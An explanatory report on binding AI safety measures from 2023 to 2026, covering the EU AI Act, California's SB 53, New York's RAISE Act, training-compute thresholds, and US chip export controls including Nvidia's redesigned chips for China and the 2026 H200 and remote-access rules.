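# Binding AI safety policy measures, 2023 to 2026: what each compels and whether it survived

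## What counts as a binding AI safety measure

A binding AI safety measure is a rule on advanced artificial intelligence that a named class of actors must follow, with a legal consequence if they do not. Those actors are mostly companies that train the largest models and companies that make or sell training chips. Most such rules date from 2023 or later, and they come from the United States and some of its states, the European Union, China and South Korea. Summit declarations, company pledges and testing agreements are more numerous, and people often count them as policy victories, but nobody breaks a law by ignoring them.

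How much the binding measures achieve is disputed. Miles Brundage, whose organisation AVERI promotes outside audits of AI companies, wrote in early 2026 in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that the AI regulations of 2025 "all have fatal flaws". He thought that industry lobbying had badly weakened the two American state laws on the most advanced models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that many other state laws dealt with less urgent risks or did harm. He also worried that political pressure from the United States could weaken enforcement of the EU's AI Act, so its effect might not last.

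*Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), a briefing for British politicians, lists three jurisdictions that have enacted laws on extreme dangers from AI: the EU in May 2024, California in September 2025 and New York in December 2025. The list is evidence against the claim that AI policy has produced nothing, though the briefing was not written as a rebuttal.

Both positions recognize the same three laws, but Brundage denies that they require enough or that they will hold. Counting laws cannot settle that disagreement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* tracked 27 enacted pieces of AI legislation across 14 states between 2023 and 2025, plus one federal law. Its tally includes any law with direct or indirect implications for private developers and deployers of AI, and only some of those laws concern catastrophic risk.

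Other sceptics focus on the politics. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht argues that AI safety is now seen as a Biden-era form of tech regulation, and that reframing a proposal does little once policymakers recognise it as the other party's from last year. An essay in Tech Policy Press expresses doubt that reports and stakeholder meetings have made comprehensive safety legislation more likely.

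Some people in the field who are sceptical of policy conclude that effort should move to technical research. If researchers can find a cheap way to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, companies will adopt it without a law, and pursuing this may be more promising than trying to out-lobby a very rich industry. This conclusion is weaker than the scepticism behind it, because even if governance has failed, technical research may not succeed. Brundage instead urges more state laws and a federal compromise, partly because companies in a hurry cut corners even where a safe method exists. Technical work has also had disappointments. *Have we already lost?*, a 2026 essay on the AI safety community's plans, includes both failed governance plans and ambitious technical research that has not paid off among its reasons for pessimism, though it still answers no to the question in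 its title. *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025) likewise said that recent events had made many governance strategies obsolete "and probably some technical safety strategies too".

That leaves the claim about governance itself, and much of it is open to checking, one measure at a time.

### Kinds of legal instrument

How long a measure lasts depends a good deal on what kind of instrument it is. The table lists the instruments roughly in order from the strongest legal basis to none.

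| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone in the class that the legislature names | The legislature, a court, or (for a US state law) Congress, by preemption: federal law displacing state law | Usually months to years |
| Agency regulation | Everyone in the class that the agency names, within powers a statute gives it | The agency, the legislature or a court | Weeks to months; days if the agency simply stops enforcing |
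| Executive order | Government agencies; companies only through powers the agencies already hold | The president or a successor | One day |
| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it | The agency that sent it | Days |
| Contract or memorandum | The parties, and in the case of many memoranda not even them | Either party, on the agreed terms | Days to months |
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody | The company that made it | At once |

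Statutes are hard to pass and hard to repeal, but they can lose their effect without any change to the text if officials choose not to enforce them. Brundage fears this could happen to the EU law.

An agency can impose or remove a rule much faster. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, published a rule on advanced chips. The rule took effect on 17 November, a month before the public comment period closed on 18 December (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Removal can be even faster. In May 2025, before another chip rule was due to take effect on the 15th, BIS announced that it would formally rescind the rule later and tell its staff not to enforce it in the meantime, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the announcement left exporters unsure whether older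 controls, which the new rule had partly moved to another section of the regulations, had lapsed too.

Executive orders are weaker still, because a president can revoke them by signing another order. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) reports that President Trump, on taking office, revoked Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI, which observers had seen as the blueprint for American policy.

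An is-informed letter is a private notice from BIS telling one company that a certain export presents a national security risk. Under BIS's regulations, the company then needs a licence for the transactions the letter covers, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier explains. BIS can impose this requirement without a public rule or comment period, even for items that are not on the control list. It sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before issuing its public chip rule on 7 October. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily (2023) said the agency was increasingly using the letters to get ahead of its own rulemaking on emerging technologies. He also complained of unequal treatment, since a competitor that has not received a letter may be free to keep selling the same item.

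So the table is only a rough guide to how much a measure constrains anyone. An is-informed letter ranks below an executive order and is about as easy to cancel, but it can stop a particular shipment the day the exporter receives the letter. Few AI statutes have such a direct effect.

Pledges rank at the bottom of the table. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* discusses the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside the state laws and the EU's code of practice. The commitments overlap with these in content, but no authority can punish a company for abandoning them. In February 2026, for example, the AI developer Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it needed nobody's permission. Pledges can also become law. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something outsiders can monitor and the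 state can enforce.

### Five questions and five labels

Since the kind of instrument does not show what a measure compels, it takes further questions to tell a constraint from an announcement:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What must they do, or refrain from doing?
3. What does a breach cost them?
4. Who enforces it, and has anyone yet done so?
5. Does it still stand on 4 December 2026?

The answer to the first question is often narrower than a law's publicity suggests. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. Penalties vary more widely. For breaches of US export controls, they can include imprisonment and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Actual penalties may fall below the maximum,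 so the fourth question covers past enforcement as well as existing powers.

Most of the dispute is about the second question, particularly whether a duty is to disclose or to refrain. A chip exporter who needs a licence must refrain from exporting the chips until it has one. A developer who must publish a safety framework or report an incident has a duty to disclose, and once it has done so, it may build and release what it likes. Brookings points out that California deliberately chose transparency over restrictions on capability. Brundage objects to that choice, saying that a company satisfies SB 53 by publishing some sort of policy, "even if it's garbage", and that, when he wrote, nobody outside the company had to check whether it followed the policy.

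Brookings presents disclosure as a way to build up the information that later rules will need, since a legislature that does not know what companies test for can hardly write a sensible standard for testing. This case for disclosure depends on those rules being passed, because without them the public has some documents and the companies have lost very little freedom.

Asma Derja uses a harder test than the five questions. Looking back on 2025 in a personal blog, she counts something as governance only if it changed deployment, design or power. She asks whether a release slowed or stopped, whether those who deployed a system faced real consequences, and whether constraints outlasted the controversy. A disclosure law could do well on all five questions and still fail her test. But her test can miss rules that work by deterrence, because a company that quietly decides against a release leaves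 little public evidence. The five questions are easier to answer from public records, and for a measure that has been law for less than a year, they may be the only ones anyone can answer.

The fifth question allows more than yes or no. Five labels cover the cases:

- **In force**: the duties apply today, as with SB 53.
- **In force but loosened**: the rule remains but allows more than it did. On 15 January 2026 BIS changed its policy on licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe the change as one from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An exporter still needs the licence, but now has a fair chance of getting it.
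- **Enacted but not yet in force**: the law has its signature and its duties start later. New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in 2027, belongs here.
- **Revoked**: the government has withdrawn the measure, or has publicly stopped enforcing it pending withdrawal. The Biden order is an example.
- **Never binding**: no legal consequence ever attached to a breach, as with the Seoul commitments.

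"Enacted" and "in force" are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes the record look stronger than it is. Of the three laws in the briefing by Miller and colleagues, New York's had been signed only weeks before the briefing and would not bind anyone for another year.

### Training-compute thresholds

To identify the most advanced models, legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and the California and New York laws start at 10^26. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can work it out before training begins, whereas nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists.

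Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. It estimates that Grok 4, a later model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10^26, fifty times the EU's threshold and five times California's. That is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

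These are outsiders' estimates. For Grok 4, Epoch AI starts from 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so that many hours at full speed would come to nearly 9 × 10^26 operations. The published figure therefore implies that the chips ran at a little over half their peak speed. Epoch warns that its inputs rest on vague public statements by xAI, but the estimate would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall under California's line. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which it marks as low-precision, would only have to be about twice too high for that model to fall under the EU's line.

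Where a company discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute is known, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model that took 7.9 × 10^24, and so wrongly placed it above the EU's 10^25 threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch counted 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that it thought were probably below but could not rule out. Developers have the true figures, so a regulator applying the threshold depends on their records.

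Even if every figure were public, these thresholds would still have their main weakness, which is that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, and so of the danger it poses. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a shift from ever larger initial training runs towards improving performance through reasoning methods and more efficient algorithms. Epoch's low-precision figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, so if both estimates are right, neither model reached 10^26. (OpenAI could still fall under the state laws, since these apply to a developer that has trained any model above the line.) Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run, and it thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once the experiments leading up to it are included.

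Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, in which case the dip would be temporary. Growth in training compute creates the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Grok-3, from February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, frontier training compute rises from the EU's threshold to California's in about 17 months, and a legislature that wanted its threshold to keep covering only the largest models would have to multiply it by five every year.

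## Chip export controls, 2022 to 2024

A training run that crosses any of these thresholds needs thousands of specialised chips. In October 2022, before any legislature had written a compute threshold into law, the United States began to restrict where companies could sell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the restrictions in October 2023 and again in December 2024. A company that wanted to ship a controlled chip to China had to apply for a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

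### Why the government chose chips

An AI system depends on algorithms, data, skilled people and computing hardware. Hardware is the easiest of these to stop at a border because it has to be physically shipped, while algorithms and data can be sent electronically. A regulator can also reach most of the world's supply of training chips by binding a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

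The government could control AI chip exports without a new law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already let the Commerce Department restrict exports on national security grounds, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already kept a numbered list of goods that need a licence for certain destinations. BIS only had to add an entry for AI chips to that list.

An ordinary export rule would not have covered most of the chips, because they are made in Taiwan. In 2022 BIS therefore created two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. Such rules apply American licence requirements to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software.

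The 2022 controls took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October, before the public comment period closed on 12 December. Companies complained that they needed more time to study the complicated rules. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

### The 2022 test and Nvidia's answer to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put advanced chips under a new control number, 3A090. Anyone exporting such a chip to China, re-exporting it there from a third country or transferring it within China needed a licence, and the bureau would review most applications under a presumption of denial. It would instead review applications case by case if they were for chipmaking items going to factories in China whose owners have their headquarters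 in the United States or certain allied countries.

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it passed two limits at once:

- **Speed:** its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Interconnect bandwidth:** it could exchange data with other chips, leaving aside ordinary memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all connections.

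The bandwidth limit made technical sense. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers train it on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between chips are slow, even fast chips sit idle part of the time.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, only just reaches both limits. According to Nvidia's datasheet, it performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 624 × 8 and 312 × 16 both equal 4,992. NVLink, Nvidia's system for connecting its chips, runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second on the A100. BIS appears to have set the limits with this chip in mind.

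By November 2022 Nvidia had a substitute for the Chinese market, the A800. Lenovo Press's product guide lists the same arithmetic speeds for the A800 and the A100, which BIS had just restricted. It gives the A800's NVLink speed as 400 gigabytes per second, as does Nvidia's datasheet for the workstation version. The chip's other main connection adds 64, for a total of 464, well below the limit of 600. The A800 therefore needed no licence under 3A090. A software setting would not have been enough to avoid the limit, because it also covered chips that buyers could program to reach 600.

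Nvidia did the same with the A100's much faster successor, the H100. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists the H100 as unavailable in China, Hong Kong and Macau, and the H800 as available there instead. According to trade reports, the H800 matched the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but its link to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the fastest H100. So for most of the following year, Chinese companies could buy chips that did over three times as much arithmetic as the A100, as long as the chips exchanged data more slowly.

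### The 2023 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips inside them. BIS removed interconnect bandwidth from the test, the National Law Review reported, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the link. Two other measures replaced bandwidth.

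The main one is total processing performance (TPP), a tidier version of the old speed measure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition. Datasheets already count these as two operations, so in practice the exporter multiplies the datasheet speed by the bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The exporter has to use the speed for dense calculations. Nvidia's datasheets often advertise a figure twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data.

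The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it because buyers could otherwise get around a TPP limit by buying more, smaller chips. If a company cut the A100 design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, and two would match one A100. But each half would also have half the area, so its performance density would be the same as the A100's.

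Control number 3A090 now had two tiers, with two ways into each:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

HMC Tech's *NVIDIA A800 Specs*, a hardware database entry, lists the chip shared by the A100 and A800 at 826 square millimetres. Its density is therefore 4,992 / 826, or about 6.04, so paragraph a.2 would cover the hypothetical half-size A100. The full A100 already falls under a.1.

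### Five chips under two rules

The table applies both tests to Nvidia's five chips. The H100 figure must be corrected before the calculation, because the 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second that Nvidia's datasheet advertises for the fastest version assumes the chip skips zeros. Lockwood's technical notes on the chip list the dense figure, without skipping, as about 1,979 trillion.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillions per second) | TPP | NVLink (GB/s) | Under 3A090 in October 2022? | Under 3A090 in October 2023? |
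|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 (reported) | 15,832 | 400 (reported) | No | Yes |
| H20 | 296 (reported) | 2,368 | 900 (reported) | No, had it existed | No |

The slower version of the H100, which plugs into a standard server slot, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,104 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, so it falls under the same controls as the faster version.

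Nvidia made the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. Its figures are less certain than the others because they come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* and the reseller page Viperatech's *NVIDIA HGX H20*, which agree with each other but are not Nvidia datasheets. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a would-be buyer could not find an official datasheet either and was advised to ask the sales team. This uncertainty has little effect on the answer in the table. If the reported speed includes the bonus for skipping zeros, the true TPP would be half as large and the chip would be even further from the limits.

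The H20's TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold in paragraph b.1. The chip also has to avoid b.2, which applies from a TPP of 1,600 if the density (TPP divided by area in square millimetres) is 3.2 or more. To do so, it must be larger than 740 square millimetres (2,368 / 3.2). Nvidia gives the area of the H100's chip as 814 square millimetres, and if the H20 uses the same one, its density is about 2.9. A chip of that size would have fallen under 3A090 at any TPP of 2,400 or more, so the H20's TPP is about 1.3 per cent below the limit for sales to China without either a licence or advance notice to BIS.

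A large chip with much of its capacity switched off has a low density, so it could pass the density test that BIS designed against clusters of small chips. Nvidia also no longer had any reason to slow the link, so the H20 has the full 900 gigabytes per second that the A800 and H800 lacked. It has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the H100 datasheet, and can access it faster. Its TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's, which makes it much weaker for training. The disadvantage is smaller when a finished model generates text, since that work often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory. The H20 stayed outside the licence requirement until 2025, when BIS restricted it and then reversed the decision.

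Both episodes happened because the rules set a published numerical limit. Manufacturers knew exactly what they could sell, and Nvidia designed chips up to the limit each time. BIS could have avoided this with a vaguer standard, but exporters would then have had to guess which sales were legal. The redesigns are also good evidence that the rules constrained Nvidia. The rules pass Derja's test for governance because they changed the design of several products made by the leading company in the field.

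### Who else the 2023 rule covered

BIS had found reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The 2023 rule therefore extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, chiefly ones that BIS already treated as a concern for national security or missile technology. BIS would presume approval for most of these countries. It would presume denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were going.

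A Chinese developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet without anyone exporting anything to China. BIS knew about this problem and asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules for checking their customers, but it did not impose such rules in October 2023.

Two provisions softened the control. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were outside 3A090 if their TPP was under 4,800, which exempted most gaming hardware. Exporters could ship data-centre chips in the lower tier, 3A090.b, to China without a licence if they notified the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before the first shipment so that officials could assess the risk. The same applied to gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. In April 2024, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a set of corrections, put shipments that need no notification under a separate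 exception.

### Memory and chipmaking tools, December 2024

If China could make its own equivalent of the H100, limits on selling it the H100 would matter much less. The 2022 rule had already covered some chipmaking equipment. It had also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories to produce certain advanced chips, even with equipment that contained nothing American. In December 2024 BIS went further on this front with two rules. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) sets out the main additions:

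- controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of related software;
- controls on high-bandwidth memory;
- 140 new names on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods;
- wider foreign direct product rules, to reach equipment made outside the United States.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, which can read data from them much faster than from ordinary memory. Thompson Hine, a law firm, describes it as critical both to training AI models and to running them at scale. Like AI chips, it was a good target for controls because few companies made it, with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron making nearly all of it. A Chinese company with a competitive processor design would still need the memory. BIS allowed some exports without a licence where they involved American or allied companies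 operating in the restricted countries. The rule did not stop sales of the H20, whose memory comes already packaged with the processor.

Both rules took effect on 2 December, with a compliance date of 31 December for certain items. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes them as intended to delay China's development of advanced AI and hinder its domestic chip industry. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the chip controls to much of the world, but it abandoned the rule before companies had to comply.

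### Penalties and enforcement

The penalties are far heavier than those in most AI laws. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to 1 million dollars for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to 300,000 dollars per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal shipment of chips worth 100 million dollars could therefore cost the exporter 200 million. BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, which for a chipmaker would mean losing most of its foreign business.

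In the largest case of the period, Seagate, an American hard drive manufacturer, agreed in April 2023 to pay 300 million dollars to settle BIS's charges that it had sold more than 7 million drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. Seagate had made the drives abroad, and BIS relied on a 2020 foreign direct product rule that applied specifically to Huawei. The sales had ended in September 2021, about a year and a half before the settlement.

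The case showed that BIS would use a foreign direct product rule against a major American company and collect a large sum, though it did not test 3A090. The settlement was still small compared with the roughly $1.1 billion in sales. Because of the delay, a lack of chip cases in 2023 and 2024 would be weak evidence of how many people were breaking the new rules.

### Whether chip controls count as safety policy

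One could object that these rules are not AI safety measures, because the government adopted them to stay ahead of China. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS linked the new controls to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, at a public briefing on 13 October 2022. Sullivan had said in the speech that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) called the policy "technology containment".

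The reasons BIS gave in the rules are mostly military. In 2022 BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, speed up military decisions, and monitor its citizens. BIS treated AI then mainly as one of the things that fast computers make possible. By 2023 it treated AI models as a danger in themselves, warning that "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction. It also named cyber attacks among the military uses of frontier models.

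The design of the rules also supports the objection. Whether a buyer gets a licence depends largely on its country and its parent company. The criteria do not include how the buyer trains its models, what it tests them for or how it secures them. A developer in Shanghai needs a licence to import any H100s, and BIS presumes it should refuse one even if the developer is careful. The rules do not limit how many H100s a careless developer in California can buy.

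The claim that the controls are really trade policy is weaker. Trade restrictions usually protect domestic sellers from foreign competition, whereas these controls took a large market away from American sellers. When a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap, BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage. BIS also exempted most gaming chips and asked for advice on sparing others that would not help to train large AI systems, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to hurt Chinese industry.

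The chip controls can be both national security policy and safety policy. The state laws define catastrophic risk partly by the damage a model could help someone do, and the weapons and cyber attacks that BIS was worried about in 2023 are much the same dangers. If fewer organisations can train a frontier model, fewer can misuse one, whatever the government's motive for restricting the chips. The rules also target the hardware needed for such training. It therefore seems reasonable to count the controls as safety policy against misuse by a rival state and the companies within its reach.

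The chip export controls do much less about accidents, or about developers losing control of a system they have built. Most frontier AI companies are American, and the controls don't limit what those companies train. Supporters sometimes argue that a lead over China gives American developers time to be careful, which it might, but the rules don't require them to use the time that way, and a company with more chips than its rivals may train larger models sooner. The controls therefore do little to address Brundage's complaint about weak duties on American developers. They do show that governments have stopped some AI companies from getting what they wanted, although most of those companies were Chinese.

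## Chip export controls loosened and partly restored, 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, the H20 was the strongest AI chip that Nvidia could sell to Chinese companies without a licence. That year the US government restricted sales of the H20, eased the restriction, and then agreed to sales of the H200, a chip more than six times as fast. In November 2026, however, it restricted the renting of chips in overseas data centres, a practice most companies had thought was legal.

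### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia in an is-informed letter that it now needed a licence to ship the H20 to China. The letter did not change the published limits. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which the published limits capped. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to 5.5 billion dollars for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

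The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales to China. The legal basis for this payment was doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Later in August, Nvidia said the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

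By then the Chinese government had begun to discourage purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors in the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. State media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and state-funded data centres could no longer use foreign AI chips.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

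On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and AMD could sell its MI325X there, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both chips have the same arithmetic speed, and therefore the same total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under two limits:

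- **Speed:** a TPP below 21,000.
- **Memory bandwidth:** less than 6,500 gigabytes per second between the chip and its memory.

The H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second and reaches about three quarters of each limit. The MI325X comes much closer. AMD advertises about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second for it, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900, and BIS appears to have set the processing limit just above that. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify.

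An exporter also has to meet a list of conditions before it gets the gentler review. The main ones are:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Exports of that chip to China and Macau, measured by total TPP, will not exceed half of what American customers have received since its launch.
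- An independent laboratory in the United States checks a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer has no military, intelligence or weapons use for the chips and will not give remote access to anyone who does.
- The exporter describes the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and lists any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

Most of these conditions protect American supply or keep the chips from the Chinese military. One applies directly to AI models. A cloud company that receives the chips needs BIS's agreement before it passes the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of any model trained on them to a user the licence does not name. No condition requires the buyer to say how it will test a model or what the model will be able to do.

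Under the rule, a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s going to Shanghai, but BIS would still presume denial if the same company wanted them for a subsidiary in another country. Re-exports from third countries also kept the presumption of denial. Most H200s come from Taiwan, so they had to enter the United States before going to China.

Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* explains that the government could legally take its 25 per cent only if the chips made that detour through American territory. It collects the money as an import tariff. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the tariff applies to narrow performance bands, including one for chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within that band.

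In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is a commercial argument for a rule whose legal authority rests on national security. A security version of the argument is that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia have less reason to build up its Chinese competitors.

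### What BIS licensed and what arrived

Nvidia and AMD asked to ship 3.4 million of these chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, across 21 applications. These figures come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon named all four as Chinese military companies in its 2026 list. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said two other companies named in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smuggling.

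Approvals on this scale are hard to reconcile with the cap. Under the cap, exporters could have shipped every approved chip only if American customers had received about 1.76 million chips of the same models.

None of the approved chips had shipped by the end of the records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". A Reuters report of 14 May, carried in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), also found no deliveries to the roughly ten approved buyers.

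Later reports of deliveries are compatible with this because they cover later months. In mid-July an American trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small quantity had shipped, and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences. Around August ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. Known deliveries therefore total about 20,000 chips, or 2.3 per cent of the number BIS had approved by May.

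That figure was low mainly because of the Chinese government, not American controls, since the American licences already existed by then. The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants* reports that in January the government authorised ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, but on conditions it had not finished writing. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, then had to approve each purchase separately.

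When the agency let chips through, it directed buyers to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware calculates that Nvidia's reported stockpile of 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, would need about 625 megawatts of power. Hong Kong's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts, and existing tenants are using much of it.

Even the small deliveries were useful to the recipients. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H200s perform about 5 × 10^18 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a company could train a model past California's threshold of 10^26 operations in just under eight months.

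### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in Malaysia or Singapore, a gap that BIS had left open in October 2023. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

BIS released an interim rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Its central duty applies to anyone who knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world. They need a licence if the data centre gives companies from China, or any other country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). BIS reviews applications case by case.

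Twelve million TPP is the combined speed of about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), which is small for frontier training. At half their peak speed, 750 such chips would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than eight years to reach California's. A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from several data centres, but BIS counts linked sites as one, and unlinked sites are of little use for training a single large model.

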